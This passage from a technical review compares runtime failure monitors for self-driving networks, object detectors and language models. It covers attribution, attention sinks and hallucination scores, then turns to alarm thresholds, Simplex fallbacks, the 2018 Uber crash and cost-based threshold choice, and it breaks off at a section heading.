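ThirdEye also outscored SelfOracle on faulty networks in both studies, by 0.96 to 0.69 in 2022 and 0.84 to 0.57 in 2024. These networks drove in sunshine on a familiar track, so the pictures looked normal until the car was already leaving the road. In one example from the 2022 paper, a faulty network drove straight on at a right-hand bend. ThirdEye's score spiked a few seconds earlier, while SelfOracle's passed the threshold only when the car was off the road. In severe weather the pictures themselves look abnormal, and SelfOracle detects this directly.

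ThirdEye may have succeeded with faulty networks simply because its alarm was always on, which would catch every failure. The researchers set its threshold using a healthy network's maps, and a faulty network might produce unusual maps all the time, even where it drives safely. In the 2022 test, ThirdEye's recall for faulty networks was almost the same one, two and three seconds before a failure. The researchers suggest that this is because the uncertainty inside these networks is always high.

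Such an alarm could help an engineer reject a bad network before installing it, but it wouldn't show a driver when to take over. One could separate the two explanations by measuring how often the alarm goes off while a faulty network is driving safely. The papers are unclear on this, because both report counting false alarms on normal laps but also measuring precision in abnormal conditions.

### Internal signals compared with outputs

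The argument for using signals from inside the network, as ThirdEye does, rests on a comparison with SelfOracle, which uses only the input. A monitor could also use the network's output, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether internal signals add anything once a monitor has the output. They used two driving networks and recordings from real roads. LaneSegNet maps the nearby lanes from seven cameras, and VAD plans the car's path for the next three seconds.

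For each network, small classifiers were trained to predict failures. One version used the network's internal features, another used its outputs, and a third used both. For VAD, the version with outputs also received the car's own motion and the current driving command, such as "turn left". The table gives the AUROC for three kinds of failure.

| Failure | Internal features | Outputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
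| Lane map wrong by more than 0.5 m on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Planned path more than 2 m from the human driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Planned path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The outputs alone did better in every row, and adding internal features didn't help. For the lane maps, adding them changed the AUROC by −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.008).

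The second row is partly circular, because the researchers used the planned path both to define the failure and to predict it. They therefore included contact with the road boundary, whose position was not given to the monitor. They also tried to predict whether the planned path came within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian. The internal features and the outputs scored almost the same on this, at 0.705 and 0.703, and neither was very useful.

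Whether access to a model's internals appears useful for predicting failures can depend on the comparison method. For one definition of failure, VAD's internal features gave an AUROC of 0.844, higher than the planned path with the driving command (0.815) or the car's motion with the command (0.753). But path, motion and command together gave 0.900.

A monitor can also achieve a high AUROC by recognising the type of manoeuvre. When failure was defined as a heading more than 10° from the human driver's, the driving command alone had an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. Among sharp turns alone, every monitor performed close to chance. The 2019 saliency predictor may have benefited from the same effect, since PilotNet's errors also grew as turns got sharper.

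Advani and colleagues also measured how unusual VAD's internal features were compared with those from training, without using examples of failure. This approach is broadly similar to SelfOracle and ThirdEye. It predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.50 using image features and 0.53 using features from VAD's overhead view of the scene. On LaneSegNet it reached 0.73, so unusual features can predict failure, but engineers can't rely on them to do so in every model.

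The audit did not test attribution methods, so its results may not apply to them. Internal features describe the network's activity, while an attribution map also contains slopes, which show how the output would respond to changes in the picture. That information could be missing from both the features and the output. The audit also used simple classifiers, and a more complex one might have extracted more from the features.

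Still, the audit shows a gap in the research on ThirdEye. Neither the 2022 nor the 2024 paper reports whether adding attribution maps to a simple monitor improves its predictions on the same drives. Such a monitor could use the car's speed and the last few seconds of steering angles, since a steering network close to failure may swing the wheel back and forth. An improvement would be good evidence that the maps are useful.

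### Monitors for complete driving systems

A steering network like DAVE-2 is a simplified stand-in for the software in a modern self-driving car. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, tested monitors on Baidu's Apollo, an open-source system with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. They ran Apollo on simulated sensor data from the CARLA simulator, so the tests included perception errors. Their monitor reads the messages the modules produce and predicts whether the car will collide within three seconds.

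On a highway where other cars cut in, the new monitor had an AUROC of 0.872, against 0.782 for SelfOracle. At a junction without protected turns, the figures were 0.965 and 0.903. The comparison favours the new monitor because it was trained on labelled collisions, and SelfOracle only on normal driving. Both did better than time to collision, a standard measure based on distance and speed, which had an AUROC of 0.711 on the highway and 0.663 at the junction.

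The results also depend heavily on what counts as a warning. At a setting meant to give false alarms on 5% of safe frames, SelfOracle gave at least one warning before 97% of the highway collisions, and the new monitor before 81%. When the researchers required ten warnings in a row, SelfOracle's share dropped to 12% and the new monitor's to 35%. SelfOracle's warnings were evidently too scattered for a system that brakes only after repeated warnings. Cheng and colleagues mention monitors based on attention maps as an existing approach but did not test one, so ThirdEye remains untested on a system of this kind.

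Other researchers have built monitors for planning software without using attribution, and Advani and colleagues summarize this work. RiskMonitor predicts collisions from the internal features of VAD and a similar planner. REDOUBT combines a check for unfamiliar conditions with the uncertainty of the output. Argus monitors the planned path and intervenes when it detects a hazard. Kuhn and colleagues used the vehicle's state and the number of detected objects to predict when a driving system would disengage, without looking inside the system.

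### Object detectors

The most dangerous error of an object detector, which draws boxes around cars and pedestrians, is often a missed object, and a missed object has no output to attribute. Steering networks don't have this problem. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) gets around it by using the correct box, drawn by a person, which isn't available in a moving car. In one example, the map showed that a detector had responded to the straps of a backpack that it then failed to report. *DExT* (2022) also uses saliency maps to study detection errors on pictures with known answers. Both methods can help an engineer understand a failure afterwards, but neither can warn of one while the car is driving.

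False detections do have an output, but their maps may look normal. *FFAM* (2024) compared average saliency maps for correct and false detections in laser scans of streets and found them similar. The detector had apparently reported false objects because it found patterns like those of real ones. However, false detections had only about a third as many laser points as correct ones, which an engineer could check without computing a map.

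Runtime monitors for detectors also need a definition of an error. Some are trained to predict the detector's average precision on each frame, a combined measure of its accuracy across object types. According to *LFA* (2026), this average can hide missed objects, so the paper counts a frame as an error if the detector misses even one object, which is closer to what matters for a pedestrian.

There is little evidence from photographs of real roads that monitors can predict failures from driving conditions alone. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tried to predict when YOLOv5x6, a widely used detector, would miss an object. Their monitors used the weather, road type, time of day and measures of image quality. A decision tree raised correct alarms on 19% of all pictures and false alarms on 21%, which was hardly better than a monitor that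 raised alarms at random (20% and 24%).

The researchers' own monitor, which uses rules that people can read, gave false alarms on only 1.4% of pictures but correctly flagged just 1.8%. The monitor caught none of the dangerous misses, where the detector failed to find a stopped car ahead. Salvi and colleagues argue that there was little left to catch, because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was least reliable. Dangerous misses remained in about 0.5% of the pictures, and knowing the weather and the light was not enough to find them.

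## Attribution and attention as checks on language and vision-language models

A language model writes its answer as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, whereas a steering network outputs one number and an image classifier outputs one label. A vision-language model also writes tokens, after processing an image along with the question. Both kinds of model can produce a hallucination, a statement that is false or that the source material doesn't support. A hallucination can read as smoothly as a correct answer, so readers can't rely on the wording to detect it. The tests closest to a critical use come from medicine, while many others use trivia or school mathematics.

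### What changes when the output is text

A language model computes a softmax over its whole vocabulary for every token, so a 20-token answer has 20 softmax values instead of one. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers usually average the logarithms instead. The result, often called token probability, measures confidence in a particular wording. A model with high confidence in a fact can still have a low score if there are many ways to phrase it.

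Attribution is also harder to interpret for generative language models, because each token they generate is first an output and then an input for the next one. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help predict "noir", but the meaning of "noir" comes from "black". When Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a model's answers to 120 questions, the model's earlier words received 29% of the attribution and the question 25%. This does not mean that the question hardly mattered. To find which part of a prompt led to a word, an engineer should hold the earlier output fixed and assign attribution only to the prompt.

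Integrated gradients can also fail their usual check, completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the change in output. Nguyen tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks can change along the path from the baseline input, and the attributions then no longer add up to the change in output. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses no such path and defines a prompt token's attribution as the change in the response's probability when the information from that token is dropped.

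Attention weights take less extra computation than attributions because the model already computes them. They determine how much information passes to each token from the tokens before it, and for each token they add up to 1. They are not attributions, since a large weight has little effect if the information it multiplies is small. A model also has hundreds of separate sets of weights, one for each "attention head", and later layers transform the results further.

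A model can attend to the right part of an image and still give the wrong answer. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested a radiology model on chest X-rays where radiologists had marked the relevant area. The model attended to that area in 90% of cases but answered correctly in only 61%, so in at least 29% of cases it answered wrongly despite attending to the right area.

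### Token probability and repeated answers

Any new score for text has two simple rivals, token probability and agreement between repeated answers. Semantic entropy, a common measure of agreement, has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Use a second model to group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

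The entropy is 0.61 if seven of ten answers are "fracture" and three are "no fracture", and 0 if all ten agree. As with an ensemble, all the answers can share the same mistake.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, measured how often this happens. On trivia questions, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.88, depending on the model. For one model, many right and wrong answers had an entropy of zero, so no threshold could separate them. On biomedical questions, another model had to withhold nearly all its answers to get its error rate down to 15% using entropy scores. Adding a classifier trained on the model's internal activity usually helped, but training it requires answers already labelled right or wrong.

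### Groundedness in clinical summaries

A summary should come from its source document, so one can check whether the model attended to the source while writing. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, did this for summaries of radiology reports and of conversations between doctors and patients. For each token t in the summary, they averaged the attention weights over all layers and heads, added up the weights within each source sentence, and kept the largest total:

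c(t) = largest total attention from token t to any one source sentence

The groundedness of a summary sentence is the average of c(t) over its tokens, or another statistic such as the maximum. A low value means the sentence may have no clear source.

The researchers tested two models on 3,265 documents. A third model, used as a judge, rated about 38% of each model's summary sentences as not fully supported by the source. The table shows the AUROC for detecting these sentences. Embedding confidence, the comparison method, uses a small separate text model to measure how similar a summary sentence is to the closest source sentence.

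| Score | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (medical) | Qwen3-8B (general) |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness, mean | 0.767 | 0.518 |
| Groundedness, maximum | 0.727 | 0.586 |
| Groundedness, median | 0.763 | 0.476 |
| Groundedness, minimum | 0.752 | 0.451 |
| Embedding confidence | 0.764 | 0.697 |

For the medical model, the best version of groundedness performed as well as a simple similarity check. For the general model, most versions were close to guessing, and even the best was well below embedding confidence. Yan and colleagues picked the best version for each model using the same labels they tested it on, so a hospital would need its own labelled sentences to choose one. They credit medical training for the difference between the models, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish this.

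Withholding the 20% of sentences with the lowest groundedness raised the share of supported sentences from 61.7% to 72.6% for the medical model. That is a useful gain for almost no extra computation, though more than a quarter of the remaining sentences still lacked full support. A summary that turns "no fracture" into "fracture" could also score high on groundedness, because it could draw heavily on the right sentence while reversing its meaning. The study doesn't compare groundedness with token probability or repeated answers.

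### Attention sinks

Attention often collects on tokens that carry little meaning, called attention sinks, such as the marker at the start of the text. One explanation is that they prevent too much mixing of information between tokens. Sinks are a problem for any confidence score that treats concentrated attention as a sign of certainty.

Suppose the last token of an answer puts 90% of its attention on the start marker and 2.5% on each of four image regions. The entropy of these weights is only 29% of its maximum, so the attention looks sharply focused. But if the start marker is excluded, the remaining attention is spread evenly over the four regions, and its entropy is at its maximum.

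Mall and colleagues correct for this in their radiology model. Its confidence score combines three measurements at the last token of the answer:

confidence = 1 − (w(1) × attention entropy + w(2) × disagreement between heads + w(3) × instability across layers)

The weights w set the importance of each part. The correction then has three steps:

1. Mark as a sink any token whose average attention is above a fixed threshold.
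2. Remove the sinks, rescale the remaining attention weights so that they add up to 1, and recompute the first two measurements.
3. Show the user both the original and the corrected confidence.

In an example with a lung mass, the correction lowered the confidence from 0.81 to 0.79. The corrected values for the clinical examples ranged from 0.79 to 0.82, which leaves little room to set a threshold. Röntgen's 1890s X-ray of a hand, an unusual input, had a value of 0.76, although the answer was correct. Given an artificial X-ray of an apple inside a chest, the model labeled the apple a breast prosthesis, and its confidence stayed high when the answer was challenged.

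These are single examples. The report gives no AUROC for the score, and the researchers describe it as uncalibrated and at an early stage. The score is measured at the last token, so it can't show which of several findings in an answer is doubtful. The model is not cleared for clinical use.

Attention sinks can also help detect errors. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) measured how much attention each token received on average from later tokens. They trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers from the highest values in every attention head. On general questions and mathematics problems, the AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.90, and the method beat other attention-based detectors in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, though most of the gains were small.

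One of those detectors uses the lookback ratio, which compares attention to the model's own answer with attention to the prompt:

lookback ratio = attention to the answer so far / (attention to the prompt + attention to the answer so far)

A high ratio suggests that the model is continuing its own text instead of using the source. Binkowski and colleagues argue that sinks within the answer raise this ratio, so the two methods partly measure the same thing. Their classifier needs labelled answers and access to the attention weights, which companies selling online access to models usually don't provide. The researchers did not compare the classifier with token probability or semantic entropy.

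How well attention signals detect hallucinations also depends on the task. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), the entropy of attention in a model's first layer detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.94 when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, but this result did not hold on datasets without such a passage. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) reports that a score based on attention to image segments detected hallucinated objects in captions of everyday photographs with an AUROC of 0.77, against 0.75 for the best comparison method.

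### Masking parts of a medical image

Of these methods, the most similar to ABC is *VIHD* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a detector for questions about medical scans. It masks the 10% of image regions that receive the most attention while the model writes its answer. It collects ten ordinary answers and ten answers with masking, groups them by meaning, and computes an entropy from both sets. On a set of radiology questions, its AUROC for one model was 0.78, compared with 0.60 for token probability and 0.49 for ordinary semantic entropy.

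The study includes the control experiment missing from the 2019 papers on ABC and the masking test. Masking the most-attended regions gave an AUROC 0.07 higher than masking random ones, so the choice of regions mattered. That choice relied on attention, however, and attribution might select different regions. Each question took 11.6 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, which may be acceptable for a radiology report but not for a moving vehicle.

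Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain*, found a cheaper way to test the role of the image. The model writes one answer, and they compute the probability of that answer with the image and again without it. For an answer of L tokens, the score is

risk = σ × (1 + |G|/L)

where σ is the standard deviation of the tokens' log-probabilities and G is the change in the answer's total log-probability when the image is present. Over 16 combinations of model and question set, the average AUROC was 0.68, against 0.57 for semantic entropy and 0.51 for token probability. For one model on pathology images, token probability had an AUROC of 0.31, so its wrong answers usually had the higher probabilities.

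Almost all of the improvement came from σ, which alone had an average AUROC of 0.67 and doesn't require the second pass without the image. The formula also conflicts with Asadi and colleagues' claim that weak sensitivity to the image is typical of hallucinations, because their score rises when the image has a large effect. Uneven confidence within an answer is therefore a better-supported warning sign than the answer's dependence on the image.

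### Removing key words from a question

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, provide evidence against a simple text version of ABC's idea, which would be to distrust an answer that depends on a few words. They asked models to choose between two scientists who fitted parts of a description, then neutralized single key words. This shifted the models' preference between the two scientists by an average of 0.50 when the original answer was right and 0.45 when it was wrong, measured in log-probability per token, so right answers depended on single words at least as much as wrong ones did.

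What happened after the removal was more informative. In one example, a question described a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but did not play with the All-Stars. The model chose Eric Clapton, who did play with them, over Rod Stewart. The researchers' explanation is that the record label was strongly associated with Clapton and outweighed the decisive clue. Removing a misleading word of this kind can let the right answer emerge, while removing a useful clue tends to leave the model undecided. Their detector has four steps:

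1. Take the model's answer and a rival answer.
2. Neutralize each key word in turn and measure how the preference between the two answers shifts.
3. Delete an influential word and repeat the measurements on the remaining words.
4. Give all the measurements to a classifier trained on answers known to be right or wrong.

The table shows the AUROC for one model, Llama-3.1-8B. SelfCheckGPT is another measure of consistency between repeated answers.

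| Score | Scientists, facts the model knows | Scientists, all | Trivia | School mathematics | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-word removal | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Key-word removal did best everywhere except in mathematics, where an error can build up over many steps instead of coming from one misleading word. It had an advantage in this comparison because its classifier was trained on labelled answers and the two agreement scores were not. But a classifier trained only on questions about scientists still reached 0.93 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, so it had learned more than facts about scientists.

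Tong and colleagues expect their method to work best when a misleading word keeps the model from recalling a fact it has learned. But by their own classification, such words caused only 11% of the errors on trivia, where the AUROC was highest, compared with 57% on reading passages. The classifier may be using other patterns as well.

Testing every word takes many runs of the model, but using attention or gradients to choose which words to test kept nearly all of the performance. This supports ABC's strategy of concentrating on important features. All of these tests used general questions. In a critical system with a trusted reference document, checking the answer against it may work better. A program that checked answers to the scientist questions against full profiles of the candidates reached 0.99.

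### Context or memory

An AI assistant in a hospital should take a patient's dose from the record in its prompt, not from similar text in its training data. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell which of these sources a model had used. When the model could recall a name without help, they removed it from a Wikipedia passage so that the model had to rely on memory, and when it couldn't, they left the name in so that it had to use the passage. The classifiers learned to distinguish the two cases from the model's internal activity.

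It did so with an F1 score of up to 0.96, averaged over the two sources, and an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.99 on two other sets of general questions. When the correct answer was placed in an unrelated passage, a harder test, the score fell to 0.72. Some of the performance may come from wording, since a classifier that used only the text of the passages reached about 0.66.

Using the wrong source was associated with more errors, which rose by up to about 70% when the model needed its memory but relied on an irrelevant passage, and by about 30% when it needed the passage but relied on memory. But Brink and colleagues found that many answers were wrong even when the model used the right source. An assistant can read the correct record and still copy the wrong number, so this classifier checks where an answer came from but does not give a confidence score for the answer.

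### Confidence in cited table cells

A system could also ask the model to cite its evidence and use the model's confidence to decide which citations to trust. Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VITAB-A* on general tables, 200 in each of three formats. They gave small open models a question and its correct answer, and asked which cells supported the answer. They measured confidence both from token probabilities and by asking the model to pick one of six certainty levels. The table gives averages over four models and three prompt styles.

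| Table format | Questions answered correctly | Cells cited correctly | Confidence from token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 49% | 34% | 71% | 81% |
| Markdown (plain text layout) | 55% | 26% | 74% | 65% |
| JSON (nested data format) | 55% | 0.9% | 57% | 49% |

The models were far too confident in every format. With JSON, fewer than one citation in a hundred was right, but average confidence was around 50%. The average alignment scores, calculated as 1 minus the Brier score, were between 0.50 and 0.62, whereas a system that always reported 50% confidence would score at least 0.75.

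Alqurnawi and colleagues conclude that confidence does not reliably indicate citation quality. Their figures show that confidence was poorly calibrated, but without an AUROC they do not show whether correct citations tended to have somewhat higher confidence than wrong ones. If they did, recalibration could still make the scores useful for tables in image or Markdown form. With JSON, there were almost no correct citations to find.

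## Turning a score into an alarm and a fallback

A person who doubts a model's citation can open the table and check it. A vehicle keeps moving while its software interprets a low score, so an engineer has to decide on the response in advance. The process usually has five steps:

1. Compute a score for each output, such as the steering angle for one camera frame.
2. Combine the scores over a short window of time.
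3. Compare the result with a threshold.
4. Raise an alarm if the result is on the wrong side of the threshold.
5. Switch to a fallback, such as a simpler controller, a safe stop or a human driver.

### Combining scores over time

A car can recover from one bad frame, so monitors usually evaluate a window of frames together. How they combine the scores matters a great deal. When Stocco and colleagues used the average score in each window instead of the highest, the F3 score fell from 0.85 to 0.61 for the version of ThirdEye based on change over time, and from 0.57 to 0.39 for SelfOracle.

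Taking the highest score in a window also makes false alarms more likely, so the engineer has to set the threshold using the highest scores of whole windows rather than the scores of single frames. If 1% of normal frames exceed the threshold independently, 14% of 15-frame windows will contain at least one. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real figure is lower, but can still be well above 1%.

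Another option is to wait for two alarms in a row, which adds another second of delay. If the windows were independent, this would cut a false alarm rate of 5% to 0.25%. But a wet stretch of road affects several windows in the same way, so the real reduction would be smaller.

Failures that last many frames make it harder to count correct alarms. A minute of dense fog can produce 60 alarms, and counting them all as correct inflates precision, although the driver needed only the first. Grewal and colleagues avoid this by assessing each failure once and ignoring the frames after the car has left the road.

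### How often false alarms occur

A small false alarm rate per window can be intolerable in a car, because an hour of driving contains 3,600 one-second windows. The table converts this rate into driving time, and its last column assumes that the windows are independent.

| False alarm rate in normal driving | Average time between false alarms | Chance of at least one in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 seconds | Almost 100% |
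| 1% | 100 seconds | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 17 minutes | 97% |
| 0.01% | 2.8 hours | 30% |
| 0.001% | 28 hours | 4% |

A driver cares most about the last column. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false alarm risk similarly for text, as the chance of an alarm at any step of a safe sequence.

Grewal and colleagues tested all five rates. Their ensembles did best at 0.1%, which would still cause a false alarm every 17 minutes on an ordinary sunny road.

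The lowest false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. To be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 0.001%, an engineer would need about 83 hours of normal driving with no false alarms. Grewal and colleagues had one normal lap for each group of simulations, and used a fitted Gamma curve to estimate how often higher scores would occur. If that estimate is wrong, the real rate could be many times the intended one.

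### Rare failures and false alarms

Even a monitor that catches most bad inputs can produce mostly false alarms if bad inputs are rare. In the 2019 experiments, an ABC threshold of 0.85 rejected 30% of ordinary digits and 81% of clothing pictures. Suppose that a system receives 10,000 pictures, of which 1% are clothing:

- Of the 100 clothing pictures, it rejects 81 and accepts 19.
- Of the 9,900 digits, it rejects 2,970.
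- Of the 3,051 rejected pictures, 81 are clothing, or 2.7%.

There are about 37 false alarms for every correct one. For half the rejected pictures to be clothing, the system would have to reject no more than 0.8% of the digits while still catching 81% of the clothing. The published curves do not suggest that ABC comes close to this.

### The Simplex architecture

An alarm is useful only if the system has something safer to do. The Simplex architecture, first developed for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems, provides a fallback. A high-performance controller normally runs the system and doesn't have to be proven safe. A second, safe controller is simple enough to analyse, and a monitor switches control between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller doesn't need to match the other's abilities.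 In a car, it might only keep to the lane and brake.

The monitor doesn't have to judge whether each command is correct. It only has to switch while the safe controller can still recover. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for an upside-down pendulum that a neural network kept balanced. Their monitor computes an instability index from the pendulum's angles and speeds x:

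index = xᵀ P x

The matrix P describes a region from which the safe controller can bring the pendulum back upright. An index of 0 means perfect balance, and 1 is the edge of the region. The monitor switches to the safe controller when the index reaches 1, and returns control to the network only when it falls below 0.1. With a single threshold of 1, an index that wavered between 0.98 and 1.02 would make the monitor switch back and forth constantly. A car could similarly slow down when confidence falls below 0.6 and speed up again only when it rises above 0.8.

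The guarantee depends on how well the engineer knows the recoverable region, as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) also emphasises. Nesti and colleagues estimated this region by looking for the largest ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that fits inside it. They found no unrecoverable states when they sampled the ellipsoid's edge with slightly different physical settings, which suggests that the estimate is cautious, though they note that sampling can't prove there are none. A single bad command could also push the pendulum past the edge before the next check. Strictly, the monitor should predict the next state to prevent this, but they left that out to save computation and never saw the problem in their experiments.

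This monitor uses no confidence score, and a pendulum doesn't require one because sensors measure its angles directly. A car must also detect pedestrians and other vehicles. If its camera network misses a pedestrian, the physical check may not detect a problem, so a low confidence score could provide a separate reason to switch to the fallback. Nesti and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates and checks for unfamiliar inputs to future work. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) had already added a switching rule based on an uncertainty monitor to the usual rule based on physical limits. The safety monitor in the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues also combines separate checks on the surroundings, the system's health and its behaviour.

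### Time to react

The alarm has to come early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph and the first signs of trouble appear three seconds, or 40 metres, before it would leave the road. The monitor needs one second to complete its window, and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car stops after 26 metres if the braking is automatic. If a driver takes another 1.5 seconds to react, it needs 46 metres and leaves the road.

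Stocco and colleagues chose the three-second limit partly because earlier work in the same simulator had found it sufficient at 30 mph. They also cite studies of seat belts that tighten before a crash, for which half a second to three seconds is enough. A warning that comes too late to hand control to the driver can therefore still leave time to tighten the belt.

A predictor trained on examples of failure can give earlier warnings. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, trained one on recordings in which a human had to take over from a self-driving system. It predicted over 86% of the failures seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate just under 15%. If it made one decision a second, it could raise up to nine false alarms a minute, so it might be better suited to slowing the car gently than to alerting the driver to take over.

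Computation takes part of the available time. In the pendulum system, the index took less than a microsecond to compute, while the network's answer took 0.3 to 3.98 milliseconds to arrive, just within the 4-millisecond limit. Memory can also be an obstacle. In tests by Grewal and colleagues, an ensemble of 50 small networks used 1.4 GB, ThirdEye 7.3 GB and SelfOracle 27.6 GB.

An engineer could save computation by running a fast score on every frame and a slow one such as ABC only on doubtful frames. If the fast score flagged 5% of the frames from a 30-frame-per-second camera, ABC would have to process 1.5 frames a second. But ABC would not run on the frames whose errors the fast score missed, including many PGD attacks if the fast score were the softmax value.

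### When the fallback is itself a risk

A fallback can make things worse, even if the alarm was right. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RESCUE* with simulated robot arms. They saved the robot's state at regular points in each attempt, then restarted it many times from each point to compare a scripted recovery with continuing the attempt. In the recovery, the arm paused and pulled back, sometimes after releasing its object.

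In one set of 66 failures, only 14 had any point from which carrying on was likely to succeed at least half the time. The scripted recovery raised that number to 33. But when the researchers weakened the robot's control by adding noise, the recovery lowered the number from 50 to 43 out of 51 failures, and with more noise, from 51 to 41 out of 87.

Alarms also tended to come too late. In the first set, the last good point to start the scripted recovery was typically about step 64 of 220, but a monitor that checked whether the arm had stopped moving raised the alarm at step 133 on average. The chance to recover often ended so early that even randomly timed alarms usually missed it, so better detection alone may not solve the problem.

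Stopping has risks on real roads too. Leong (2026), in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, describes the US regulator pressing developers whose driverless cars block emergency services. A car that stops in its lane at every doubtful score could block them in the same way. A military vehicle that stops may also become a target or fail its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that, in simulated driving missions with faults, a monitor that checked only the current state of the mission triggered an average of 30 fallbacks, while one that predicted whether the vehicle would stay safe triggered about three.

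A milder response than an emergency stop is to reclassify the areas of the picture where the network has probably failed. Kuhn did this with a second network, which correctly identified 63% of the road users in those areas. Another of Kuhn's methods gave less weight to whichever sensor was likely to fail, which improved object detection by 4.6%. Both methods could reduce how often the car needs an emergency stop, but they don't replace it.

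### Handing control to a human

The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how a measure against false alarms can delay a necessary response. The car detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to METRO Magazine. When the software recognised the emergency, a feature called "action suppression" held back braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added it to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*. At 39 mph, the speed at impact, a car travels 17 metres in a second.

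During that second, the system alerted the operator and handed back control. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, she had been looking down towards her phone, looked up about a second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The agency named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

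Uber's rules required operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, but a rule can't guarantee attention during hours of uneventful driving. The system handed over control more gradually for events it could anticipate, such as leaving the mapped area. It sounded an early alert, and if the operator didn't respond, it sounded another and slowed the car, according to the NTSB's full report. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision avoidance could have been an independent fallback, but it was designed to switch off while Uber's system was being tested. A human is therefore an unreliable fallback for a sudden alarm unless the car also starts to slow down by itself.

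### Choosing a threshold from costs

The right threshold depends on what a miss and a false alarm cost. Let p be the probability of failure, M the loss that a correct alarm prevents, and F the cost of a false alarm. An alarm is worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

p > F / (F + M)

If a correct alarm prevents 99 times as much harm as a false alarm causes, the system should respond whenever the probability of failure is above 1%. If the fallback works only half the time, the expected benefit of a correct alarm halves and the threshold rises to about 2%. The rule requires a calibrated score, because the score has to be a real probability of failure.

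With an uncalibrated score such as ABC, the engineer can compare thresholds on test data instead. If q is the share of bad inputs, R the recall and f the false alarm rate, the average cost per input is

cost = q × (1 − R) × M + (1 − q) × f × F

In the example with 1% clothing pictures, an ABC threshold of 0.85 is better than no alarm only if M is at least 37 times F. That ratio could be reasonable if a miss means a collision and a false alarm means a brief slowdown, but not if every false alarm means an emergency stop on a motorway.

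Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied the same reasoning to robots that stop and start again after an alarm. They calculated the highest false alarm rate at which a monitor saves more than it costs:

break-even rate = [p / (1 − p)] × d × c × (T − t) / K

Here p is the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures caught, c the cost of one time step, T the length of a failed attempt, t the average time of the alarm and K the cost of a false alarm. All costs are measured in resets of the robot. For the monitor that checked for movement, the values were

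0.159 × 0.879 × 0.00103 × (220 − 133) / 1.24 = 0.010

The monitor could therefore raise false alarms on at most 1.0% of successful attempts before it became worse than never intervening, but it raised them on 7.25%. Even for a perfect detector that recognised every failure immediately, the limit would be only 2.0% to 3.3%. The monitors passed 61 of 75 tests based on detection and timing, but using them was not clearly better than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons.

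These limits are so strict because a miss did little harm. Every failed attempt ran out of time, which wasted less than a quarter as much as a reset does. In a car, a miss can mean hitting a pedestrian, so the monitor can justify far more false alarms. The same method works for cars, but with different percentages.

### Why a threshold may fail elsewhere

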